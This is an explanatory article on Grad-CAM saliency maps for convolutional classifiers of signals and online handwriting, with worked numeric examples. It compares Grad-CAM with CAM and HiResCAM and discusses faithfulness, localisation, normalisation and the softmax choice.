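# Grad-CAM heat maps as explanations of time-series and handwriting models

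## Background: convolutional networks, heat maps and pen trajectories

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a method for explaining the decisions of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. It produces a heat map, a layer of colour over the input that is warm where the input supported a given class and cold elsewhere. People use these maps to find out which parts of an input made the model choose a class. Those parts could be a patch of a photograph, a stretch of time in a heartbeat recording, or some of the points a stylus passed through in writing a letter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for photographs in *Grad-CAM*, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work, but the arithmetic is easier to follow on a short signal.

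### From a signal to a class score

A sensor might produce the ten readings 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1. The signal rises from 1 to 7, stays there for four readings and drops back to 1.

A convolutional layer slides a short list of numbers, called a filter, along these readings. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the readings underneath and adds up the products. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, uses the filter (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as an example. Applied to these readings, this filter gives the moving average 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1. A filter of (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the first reading under it from the third, which gives 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, −6, −6, 0. Most networks then replace negative values with zero (a step called ReLU, for rectified linear unit), leaving 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The output is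 now positive only where the readings rise. The mirror-image filter, (1, 0, −1), detects drops instead and gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0 after ReLU.

Each of these rows of outputs is a feature map. It keeps the order of the signal. The sixes in the rise map are near the left because the rise comes early. Grad-CAM and similar heat maps depend on this property. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and the next layer takes all their feature maps together as its input. The filter values are learned rather than chosen by hand. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them over many labelled examples to improve the network's answers.

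Because the layer applies the same filter everywhere, a rise at the fortieth reading gets the same response as a rise at the fourth. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives a small demonstration with images. Two networks learned to tell plus signs from circles placed near the centre of the picture, and both got every training image right. On shapes near the corners, where neither network had ever seen one, the network without convolution dropped to 73.3% while the convolutional network stayed at 100%. (Part of the credit goes to pooling, which comes next.)

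Pooling shortens a feature map. If the network keeps only the larger value of each neighbouring pair, the rise map becomes 6, 6, 0, 0. Each remaining cell depends on four of the original readings, which form its receptive field. With each further layer, the receptive fields grow and the maps usually get coarser, so a heat map computed late in the network has blurry edges when it is stretched back to the length of the input. Global pooling reduces a whole feature map to one number and discards the position of the event. Global average pooling takes the mean, which is 12/8 = 1.5 for the unpooled rise map; global max pooling would give 6. The choice changes what the network can measure. *A convolutional framework for detecting event-driven dynamics in energy price series* (2026) explains that, for price data, a maximum captures the strongest local response in the window, while a sum captures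 the cumulative strength.

The final layer multiplies these summaries by learned weights and adds them up, once per class. Suppose the weights for "step up" are 2 for rises and −1 for drops. The class score, also called the logit, is then 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one. If the only other class has a score of 0.5, "step up" gets a probability of about 73%. Explanations usually start from the score, not the probability, because the probability of a class can go up merely because the scores of other classes went down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason in connection with a related technique.

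The gradient measures how much the class score changes for a small change in some number earlier in the network. Adding 1 to any cell of the rise map raises the map's mean by 1/8 and the score by 2/8, so the gradient of the score with respect to that cell is 0.25. For a cell of the drop map it is −0.125. Software computes these gradients in a single backward pass through the network, which can continue past the feature maps to the ten readings. In this toy network every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, but in networks with more layers after the feature map the gradient generally varies from cell to cell.

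### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each position in an input a number, called its salience, with respect to one class. A heat map is a saliency map shown in colour.

The gradient version for deep image networks goes back to Simonyan and colleagues. They start with a model whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any one image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient supplying the weights. They therefore took the size of the gradient at each pixel as its salience (for colour images, the largest size across the three colour channels). Such a map holds only for that image and, strictly speaking, only for small changes to it. Grad-CAM also uses gradients but takes them at the feature maps of a late layer, which makes its maps coarser and usually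 less speckled.

### Where the object is, and what the model used

Some people use these maps to find where an object is in an image, or where an event such as an abnormal heartbeat or a machine fault is in a signal. Others want to know what the model used. Localisation is how well a map covers the region that people have marked, and faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model computed. The literature has often treated one as a substitute for the other.

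Definitions of faithfulness differ in strictness. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. In a shorter companion paper, also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) use a local definition, in which the map has to be accurate only about the parts of the model relevant to the image at hand. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) also requires the map to be complete, so that it highlights all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. A map that neatly covers the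 object is highly plausible, so good localisation can easily lead people to trust a map more than they should.

Localisation is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that annotators can outline a tumour or a dog but not the evidence a network uses, which may not coincide with the object. If a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, a faithful heat map will score poorly on localisation.

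Birchfield built this situation by training a model to tell cats from automobiles, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every automobile image in the training set. The model got 98.0% of test images right when the square was present and 63.0% when it was not, so it had almost certainly learned to rely on the square. On the test images with the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside that corner every time. Grading the map by how well it covers the car would have marked it as wrong, even though it correctly showed what the model relied on. On images without the square, the peak still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time, which is harder to interpret. Birchfield takes this as a sign that the model still relies on that spot. A control supports the idea that training put the peak there, since a model trained without the square put none of its peaks in the corner, even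 on marked images. But the position of the peak cannot show whether the blank corner drove each of those individual decisions.

It is also possible to deliberately improve one of the two properties without improving the other. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same network, both trained to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI slices. One version was also trained to make its Grad-CAM map change along with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point of that version's map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 36.02% of cases, compared with 27.24% for the other version.

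Faithfulness did not clearly improve. The researchers used an insertion test, which restores pixels to a blank image in order of salience and tracks the class probability, and a deletion test, which removes them in the same order. The new version scored better than the old one on insertion (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better) but worse on deletion (0.41 against 0.36, lower being better), and both scored 0.57 on a third measure, based on removing whole regions. Since these differences are no larger than the spread across the five splits of the data, the safest reading is that faithfulness did not measurably change. Earlier work had also shown that tumour type in this dataset is predictable from image content outside the tumour, so a map that extends beyond the tumour's outline may be the more accurate account of a classifier trained on it.

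### Signals and pen trajectories

A univariate signal is an ordered list of numbers, like the ten readings above. A multichannel, or multivariate, signal is several such lists recorded over the same period. A standard electrocardiogram, for example, has twelve leads that record the same heartbeat. A filter for a multichannel signal has one row of weights per channel, and at each position the layer adds the weighted readings from all channels into a single number. The feature map therefore has a time axis but doesn't show how much each channel contributed.

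Offline handwriting is an image of the page, a grid of pixels most of which show blank paper. Online handwriting is a list of pen-tip coordinates, recorded by a device such as a tablet in the order the writer produced them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) store each online character as a sequence of two-dimensional points, which a network receives as a signal with two channels, horizontal and vertical position. Their digits and Latin letters come from the Unipen collection, and each has exactly 50 points. Their Chinese characters come from the CASIA-OLHWDB collection, cover 3,755 classes from 300 writers and keep their original lengths. They removed the markers for the ends of strokes from the Chinese characters and joined the strokes into one sequence, so the network receives each jump of the lifted pen as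 a longer step in that sequence.

If two people draw the same 0, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the images are the same but the lists of pen positions are very different. A network trained on these lists can use that difference.

Localisation is of little use for judging heat maps over pen points, because the whole trajectory of a recorded letter is the object. A dog in a photograph takes up only part of the frame, so somebody can draw a box around it. The main question left for a heat map over pen points is whether it is faithful.

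### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the model misclassify it. In photographs, this change can be invisible because the texture of natural images masks faint noise. A pen stroke has no such texture, and Tamura and colleagues note that the same kind of noise appears as visible jitter along the line.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients. The black-box case is the realistic one for commercial handwriting recognition, where the service typically returns only its final answer. A black-box attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on their own model and then submitting the altered input to the target. Tamura and colleagues test a strict form of transfer attack, with a single attempt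 and no feedback.

A perturbation can be compared with a heat map because both are supposed to show where a model is sensitive. Simonyan and colleagues described the gradient as marking the pixels where the least change has the most effect on the class score, which are the pixels an attacker would like to find. If a heat map were a good guide to sensitivity, we would expect attacks to concentrate where its values are high.

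The expectation is reasonable but far from guaranteed, as the ten readings show. Adding 1 to any of the eight cells in the rise map, including those that hold 0, increases the score by 0.25, so the score is equally sensitive to all of them. But only the two cells that hold 6 contributed to the score. A map of contributions can therefore look quite different from a map of sensitivities for the same network.

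In an early test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network assigned more than 99.99% probability to "airliner", and then computed the Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog. The maps still highlighted both animals, which the researchers took as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. This is impressive localisation, but it is odd as an explanation, because the network assigned almost no probability to either animal and the two maps don't show what led it to predict "airliner".

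### From CAM to Grad-CAM on signals

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the direct predecessor of Grad-CAM. The paper was released in December 2015 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. CAM works only for networks that apply global average pooling directly before the final layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained first, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Grad-CAM followed in October 2016 and removed the restriction by using gradients.

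Wang, Yan and Oates applied CAM to one-dimensional signals almost immediately, in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (November 2016). On a benchmark with three signal shapes, the map for one class highlighted a sharp drop, and the map for another highlighted a long plateau in the middle. Two years later, a review by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also used CAM to examine what time-series networks rely on.

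Grad-CAM is now also used on signals. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) lists it among the methods that give each value in a time series a score between 0 and 1, and *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of a heart rhythm disorder. In 2026 Tamura and colleagues used the map in an attack, to decide which points of a handwritten character to delete and where to insert new ones.

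## How Grad-CAM computes a map for one class

To compute a Grad-CAM map, the user chooses one input, one class and one convolutional layer. The class is usually the one the network predicted, but it can be any class the network scores.

### The steps, with a small example

Grad-CAM starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes a score for every class from the input and the software saves the chosen layer's feature maps. Suppose this layer has two feature maps of four cells each, A¹ = (0, 2, 4, 2) and A² = (4, 2, 0, 0).

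A backward pass then gives the gradient of the class score with respect to each of these eight cells. To get the gradient for one class, Selvaraju and colleagues start the backward pass with a 1 for that class and a 0 for all the others. In this example, the gradients are (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4) for A¹ and (−0.5, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1) for A². Slightly increasing any cell of A¹ would therefore raise the score, while slightly increasing any cell of A² would lower it.

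Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each feature map. The result is one number per map, the channel weight:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢᵏ

Here c is the class and yᶜ is its score. Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Aᵢᵏ is the value in its i-th cell, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The fraction ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢᵏ is the gradient for that cell. For images, i runs over all rows and columns. The weights in the example are 2.0/4 = 0.5 for A¹ and −1.0/4 = −0.25 for A².

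Selvaraju and colleagues call the channel weight a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps, meaning that Grad-CAM treats those layers as a weighted sum with one weight for each map. Averaging the gradients discards the differences between cells, so the third cell of A¹, with a gradient of 0.8, gets the same weight of 0.5 as its neighbours.

The next step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative values with zero:

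Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Lᶜ is the map for class c, and it has as many cells as the feature maps.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × A¹ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.25 × A² | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Divided by the largest value | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The map still has to be stretched to the size of the input, which might have forty readings where the map has four cells. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. Captum, a software library of explanation methods, copies the nearest cell by default, so its maps look blocky. Finally, the software normalises the map, typically by dividing it by its largest value, so it runs from 0 to 1 and can be shown in colour.

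The finished map, (0, 0.25, 1, 0.5), peaks in the third cell, where A¹ responded most strongly. The first cell is 0 even though A² responded strongly there, because that response counted against the class. Someone looking at the map cannot tell this cell from one where no feature map responded.

The method has hardly changed in ten years, and Birchfield teaches the same gradient, average, weighted sum and ReLU in 2026. It also works for numbers other than class scores, as long as they have a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

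### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM in some networks

CAM, the older method, uses the same kind of weighted sum but takes its weights directly from the network's final layer:

Mᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏ

Here wₖᶜ is the learned weight that connects the k-th feature map to class c. With global average pooling directly before the final layer, as CAM requires, the class score is

yᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ × (1/Z) Σᵢ Aᵢᵏ

The two sums in the class score can be taken in either order. Summing over the feature maps first gives yᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Mᵢᶜ, leaving out a constant that has no effect on the gradient, so the class score is the average of the CAM map. Because the cells add up to this score, apart from the factor 1/Z, Zhou and colleagues could read the value in each cell as that position's importance for the class.

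What does Grad-CAM give for the same network? Adding 1 to a single cell of Aᵏ raises the average of that map by 1/Z, and therefore raises the score by wₖᶜ/Z. The gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging it changes nothing, and the channel weight is αₖᶜ = wₖᶜ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z. Normalisation removes this constant. (The main text of the Grad-CAM paper states that α and w are equal, without the 1/Z. That is exactly true if the network adds up the cells of each map instead of averaging them, which is how Zhou and colleagues write their formula.)

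The "step up" network from the background section is an example. It has eight cells per feature map and weights of 2 for rises and −1 for drops. Its CAM map is (0, 12, 12, 0, 0, −6, −6, 0). Before the ReLU, its Grad-CAM map is one eighth of that, (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0, −0.75, −0.75, 0), and the cells add up to the class score, 1.5.

Several popular families of image networks end this way, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). For the last convolutional layer of these networks, Grad-CAM is CAM with a ReLU.

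Other networks, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, pass their feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell of every map. These networks therefore have no single weight linking a feature map to a class, which CAM requires. Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers with a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, then train the resulting networks on 1.3 million images. Accuracy fell most for AlexNet. The share of images for which its top guess was wrong rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

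Grad-CAM does not require rebuilding or retraining the network, because the backward pass can compute a gradient through the fully connected layers as they are. This matters because a rebuilt and retrained network is a different network, so its map would explain its own decisions rather than those of the original. With Grad-CAM, however, the gradient can differ between cells, so the values in the map no longer have to add up to the class score.

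### Which layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but most people use the last one. Later convolutional layers tend to respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after them lose positional information. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

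A Grad-CAM map is quite coarse. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so for a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. When the researchers used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network to outline objects, the network missed some bicycles. They suspected that the maps were too coarse to capture such thin shapes.

Earlier layers have finer grids but don't produce better maps. For the class "tiger cat", the maps located the cat less and less well as the researchers used layers closer to the input. They think this happens because early layers have small receptive fields and respond to local features that matter mostly to the next layer. The linear approximation is probably also worse for early layers, since more of the network lies between them and the score.

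*Winsor-CAM* (2025) argues that using only the last layer can miss simpler features that earlier layers detect. Its method computes a Grad-CAM map for every convolutional layer and combines them, giving more weight to layers with higher importance scores. To keep a few extreme scores from dominating, it clips them at a percentile that the user sets. Users don't have to pick one layer, but the percentile they choose also changes the map.

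### Before or after the softmax

The original method uses the gradient of the class score before the softmax is applied. Some software uses the gradient of the probability instead, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) report in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* The two choices can give very different maps.

The probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out what this does to Grad-CAM. Before the ReLU, the map for the probability of class c is

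pᶜ Σₖ pᵏ (Eᶜ − Eᵏ)

where the sum runs over all the other classes k, pᵏ is the probability of class k, and Eᵏ is the ordinary map for the score of class k, also before the ReLU. The map is thus a mixture of differences between the target's map and the maps of its rivals, and the most probable rivals count most.

Suppose there are only two classes, the first with the map from the worked example, (−1, 0.5, 2, 1), and the second with the map (0, 0, 2, −1). The difference is (−1, 0.5, 0, 2). The third cell, previously the peak, drops to zero because it supports both classes equally, and the fourth cell becomes the peak. Both maps are correct. The score-based map shows what supported the class, and the probability-based map shows what supported it over the alternative. In Cai's example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the score-based map for "tiger cat" also lit up the dog, and the probability-based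 map did not.

Lerma and Lucas have a more fundamental objection to using scores. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the input, the gradients of the scores change, and so can the maps. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for an input and everything near it but have quite different Grad-CAM maps. Training does little to prevent this, because the usual training objective depends on the scores only through the probabilities. The argument is purely mathematical, though, and doesn't establish how large the effect is in networks that people train in practice.

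Probabilities also cause a practical problem when the network is almost certain, because every pᵏ in the formula is then close to zero and the map fades. In Cai's example, the network gave a picture of an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the score-based map highlighted the animal but the probability-based map did not. Normalisation can brighten a faint map, but numbers this small easily get lost in rounding errors. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they accept that Grad-CAM may do better with scores for this reason. To solve this, Cai takes the gradient of the score plus the logarithm of the probability. This gives the ordinary map plus the weighted differences from the other classes, so the ordinary map remains even when the differences vanish.

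### Evidence against a class

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports a class. They expected negative cells to belong to other classes in the picture. The ReLU works well for locating objects, and leaving it out raised the error in their localisation test from 59.65% to 74.98%. The case for using it is weaker when someone wants to know why the network rejected a class.

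Captum leaves the ReLU off by default and returns the signed values, which are (−1, 0.5, 2, 1) in the worked example. Two people who report a "Grad-CAM map" of the same network may therefore have different numbers, so it helps to check whether each of them applied the ReLU.

Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map that shows only the evidence against a class. In the example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, the weighted sum becomes (1, −0.5, −2, −1), and the ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0, 0). The 1 is the −1 that the ordinary map set to zero, with its sign flipped. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps counterfactual explanations, and say that removing what is in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. This may not always happen, because gradients describe small changes and removing a whole dog from a picture is a large one.

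The position of the ReLU also affects the map. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) uses a variant that applies the ReLU to each weighted feature map before adding them up, so that negative maps cannot cancel positive ones. In the example, A² contributes nothing, the sum is (0, 1, 2, 1) and the normalised map is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which raises the second cell from 0.25 to 0.5. The variant also sets values below 0.3 to zero, which would remove the second cell from the ordinary map but not from this one.

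Cai argues from the Shapley value that the ReLU belongs after the sum. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that divides a total among players according to what each contributes on average. If the positions in the map are the players, a position's contribution is its total over all feature maps, and only the sign of that total matters. This seems right for an explanation. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the class score is a sum in which negative evidence cancels positive evidence, so a map that leaves out the cancellation gives the second cell too much credit. The paper that introduced the variant supports it with results on ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the informative parts of images, but this is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

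### What normalisation hides

Dividing a map by its own largest value removes all information about its overall strength. If every gradient in the worked example were a thousand times smaller, the channel weights would be 0.0005 and −0.00025, and the weighted sum would be (−0.001, 0.0005, 0.002, 0.001). The normalised map would still be (0, 0.25, 1, 0.5). As long as at least one cell is positive, the brightest point gets the value 1, however weak the evidence is.

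This is partly why a class with almost no probability can get a bright map. In the photograph that the researchers had altered until the network predicted "airliner", the dog's class had a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and the cat's 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but both maps were clear. A probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ means that the score for "airliner" was about 46 higher than the score for the dog. The dog's own score was not necessarily low, and Grad-CAM does not compare the two scores. Even if the alteration had made the dog's map much weaker, normalisation would have restored it to full brightness.

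The same thing can happen with ordinary photographs. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) computed maps for the class "dog" using a network that tells cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. The map for one picture of a cat was brighter than the map for a picture of a dog.

The strength of a map can help determine whether a class is present in the picture, but only before normalisation. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues treated a class as absent if the largest value in its map fell below a threshold.

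A simple remedy is to divide all the maps in a set by the same number. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends this, and uses the 99th percentile of all values in the set rather than the maximum, so that a single outlier does not darken every other map. Li and colleagues also use a common scale, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles across a dataset, and keep the negative values. They found that the correlation between the sum of each map and the network's class score rose from 0.754 to 0.995 for cats and dogs, and from 0.532 to 1.000 for ultrasound images of breast tissue.

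In a network that ends in global average pooling, the cells of the unnormalised map add up to the class score (apart from a constant), so a correlation near 1 is expected from the algebra. The improvement confirms that normalising each map separately had destroyed information, but it is little evidence that the map highlights the right places.

A common scale also can't correct bad channel weights. In a small attention-based network tested on images of handwritten digits, stronger maps tended to go with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.678 using separate scales and −0.811 using a common one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of the gradients.

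### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that a network relied on the cat in an image, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which produces a map at the resolution of the input. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation.

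Guided backpropagation runs a backward pass to the pixels but changes what happens at each ReLU. Suppose the values 3, −1 and 2 enter a ReLU in the forward pass, and the gradients 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 reach it in the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass zeroes the second gradient, because the ReLU set −1 to zero, and passes on (0.5, 0, −0.2). Guided backpropagation also zeroes negative gradients, so it passes on (0.5, 0, 0). Its pictures are much cleaner, but Springenberg and colleagues note that they no longer show a true gradient.

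Guided Grad-CAM stretches the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation. The product is 0 wherever the Grad-CAM map is 0, even if guided backpropagation shows detail there. For the class "tiger cat", the combined picture shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog.

Nearly all the information about the class comes from the Grad-CAM half. On its own, guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for the cat as for the dog. Draelos and Carin cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so sharp stripes in the picture may be there because the cat has stripes, whether or not the network needed them to recognise it.

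### Computing cost

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass, which stops at the chosen layer. Computing a map for another class on the same input needs only another backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM takes more computation because its backward pass continues to the pixels.

Methods that avoid gradients are usually much slower than Grad-CAM. An occlusion map covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again for each patch. ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, finds its channel weights by running the network once for every feature map in the layer, which can mean hundreds or thousands of runs per image. Cai timed both CAM methods with the network ResNet-50 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Grad-CAM took 30 minutes, and ScoreCAM took more than 32 hours.

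## What is lost when the gradients are averaged

Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one number, so it gives a response at the start of a signal the same importance as an equal response at the end. But a later layer can give one position a large weight and the other a weight of zero, and averaging the gradients erases that difference.

### A peak at a position the network ignores

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a network has a single feature map, A = (1, 2, 3, 2). The final layer multiplies the map's four cells by the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and adds the products, so the class score is 1 + 2 = 3. The score would be 3 whatever values the third and fourth cells held.

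The gradients equal the weights and average 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1). This map peaks in the third cell, and 62.5% of its total falls on the two cells with zero weight. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead gives (1, 2, 0, 0), which is zero in those two cells and adds up to the class score of 3.

A better channel weight would not help, because any positive weight only scales A and normalisation removes the scale, leaving the same map, (0.33, 0.67, 1, 0.67).

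Draelos and Carin described this defect in 2020. They point out that a weighted feature map keeps the relative sizes of the original values, and that its signs either all stay the same or all flip. The gradients may indicate a different change, such as flipping the signs in only half of the map. If the final weights in the example were (1, 1, −1, −1), their average would be 0 and the feature map would vanish from the Grad-CAM map, even though its first two cells would add 3 to the score and its last two would subtract 5.

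The averaging probably comes from CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues set out to generalise. It loses nothing in the networks that CAM can handle, because the gradient there is the same in every cell of a feature map. In other networks, it treats a feature map as equally important at every position.

To work out what is lost by making that assumption, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put all the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column by its mean, which gives every column the same flat spatial pattern. One could instead find the single spatial pattern that best fits the whole table when scaled up or down for each feature map. In the four-cell example, that pattern would be proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0).

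They proved that weights built from the best pattern are at least as close to the true gradients as Grad-CAM's weights, and strictly closer unless a flat pattern is best. The distance matters because it limits the error in using the weights to predict how small changes affect the score. For example, adding 1 to the third cell of A leaves the score unchanged, but a weight of 0.5 implies that the score rises by 0.5.

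On real images, the best single pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares), so Grad-CAM's flat pattern cannot account for more than that.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's remedy is to skip the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), multiplies every cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

Hᵢᶜ = Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢᵏ) Aᵢᵏ

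Here Hᵢᶜ is the value of the map for class c in cell i. The ReLU, normalisation and stretching follow as in Grad-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, the method needs one forward and one backward pass.

The change can be modest. For the two feature maps in the previous section's worked example, HiResCAM gives (−2, 0.6, 3.2, 0.8) before the ReLU. After normalisation, this becomes about (0, 0.19, 1, 0.25), compared with (0, 0.25, 1, 0.5) for Grad-CAM. Both heat maps peak in the third cell, but the fourth cell is half as bright with HiResCAM.

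For some networks, Draelos and Carin could prove that the map is correct. They consider a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. Its class score is

yᶜ = b + Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ Aᵢᵏ

where b is a constant and wᵢₖ is the learned weight for cell i of feature map k. The gradient for that cell is simply wᵢₖ, so the HiResCAM value at position i is Σₖ wᵢₖ Aᵢᵏ. This is exactly the part of the class score that comes from position i, and the whole map adds up to the score minus the constant. People read a linear regression in the same way, multiplying each coefficient by the value of its variable to see what that variable contributed to one prediction. Grad-CAM averages the coefficients first.

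HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the last feature map, not to pixels or individual readings. Each cell's receptive field may cover a large part of the input, and HiResCAM doesn't show which part of that field produced the cell's response.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of a network that uses global average pooling before the fully connected layer, as an ordinary ResNet does. The maps can differ in networks that pass the feature maps to the classifier without pooling them, and at earlier layers of almost any network.

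This also makes it hard to conclude much from similar maps. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) compares the two methods on two images made from malware files and reports strikingly similar maps, but predicts larger differences at intermediate layers. The similarity may come from the architecture, in which case it is not evidence that averaging is safe in another network.

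Cai shows that HiResCAM's values are the Shapley values of the positions if one approximates the network by a linear function around the input, which is generally not true of Grad-CAM's values. Averaging can still help, because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas the feature maps dependably preserve the layout of the input. Grad-CAM keeps more of that layout, which Cai treats as a separate merit of an explanation. However, averaging removes real differences between positions along with the noise, and in the four-cell example, which had no noise, it removed only real differences.

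### What people saw in the two kinds of map

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined objects from 20 classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. With the usual pooling, the methods would have produced identical heat maps.

Their first measure, taken on 1,449 validation images, was the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. For HiResCAM it was 0 in every class. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet. The zeros follow from the proof and add no evidence, because in these networks the locations used are by definition the HiResCAM map. The Grad-CAM distances are more informative because they show that its maps differed from the locations used in all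 20 classes.

Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped slightly more with the objects. The researchers measured the area shared by a map and the annotated outline as a percentage of the total area the two covered. They chose the best brightness threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% in the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps without knowing which method had produced which. Five workers answered three questions about each of 250 pairs, for a total of 3,750 judgements. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers named Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 13% named HiResCAM's. Potted plants were an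 exception on size, as 68% of answers named HiResCAM's highlight as bigger.

So the less faithful map usually looked better. Anyone choosing between explanation methods by eye would tend to pick Grad-CAM here, for a reason unrelated to how the networks reached their decisions. When Draelos and Carin went through one photograph step by step, the extra coverage seemed to come from strongly responding feature maps. These maps happened to cover more of the object, and averaging had given them too much influence.

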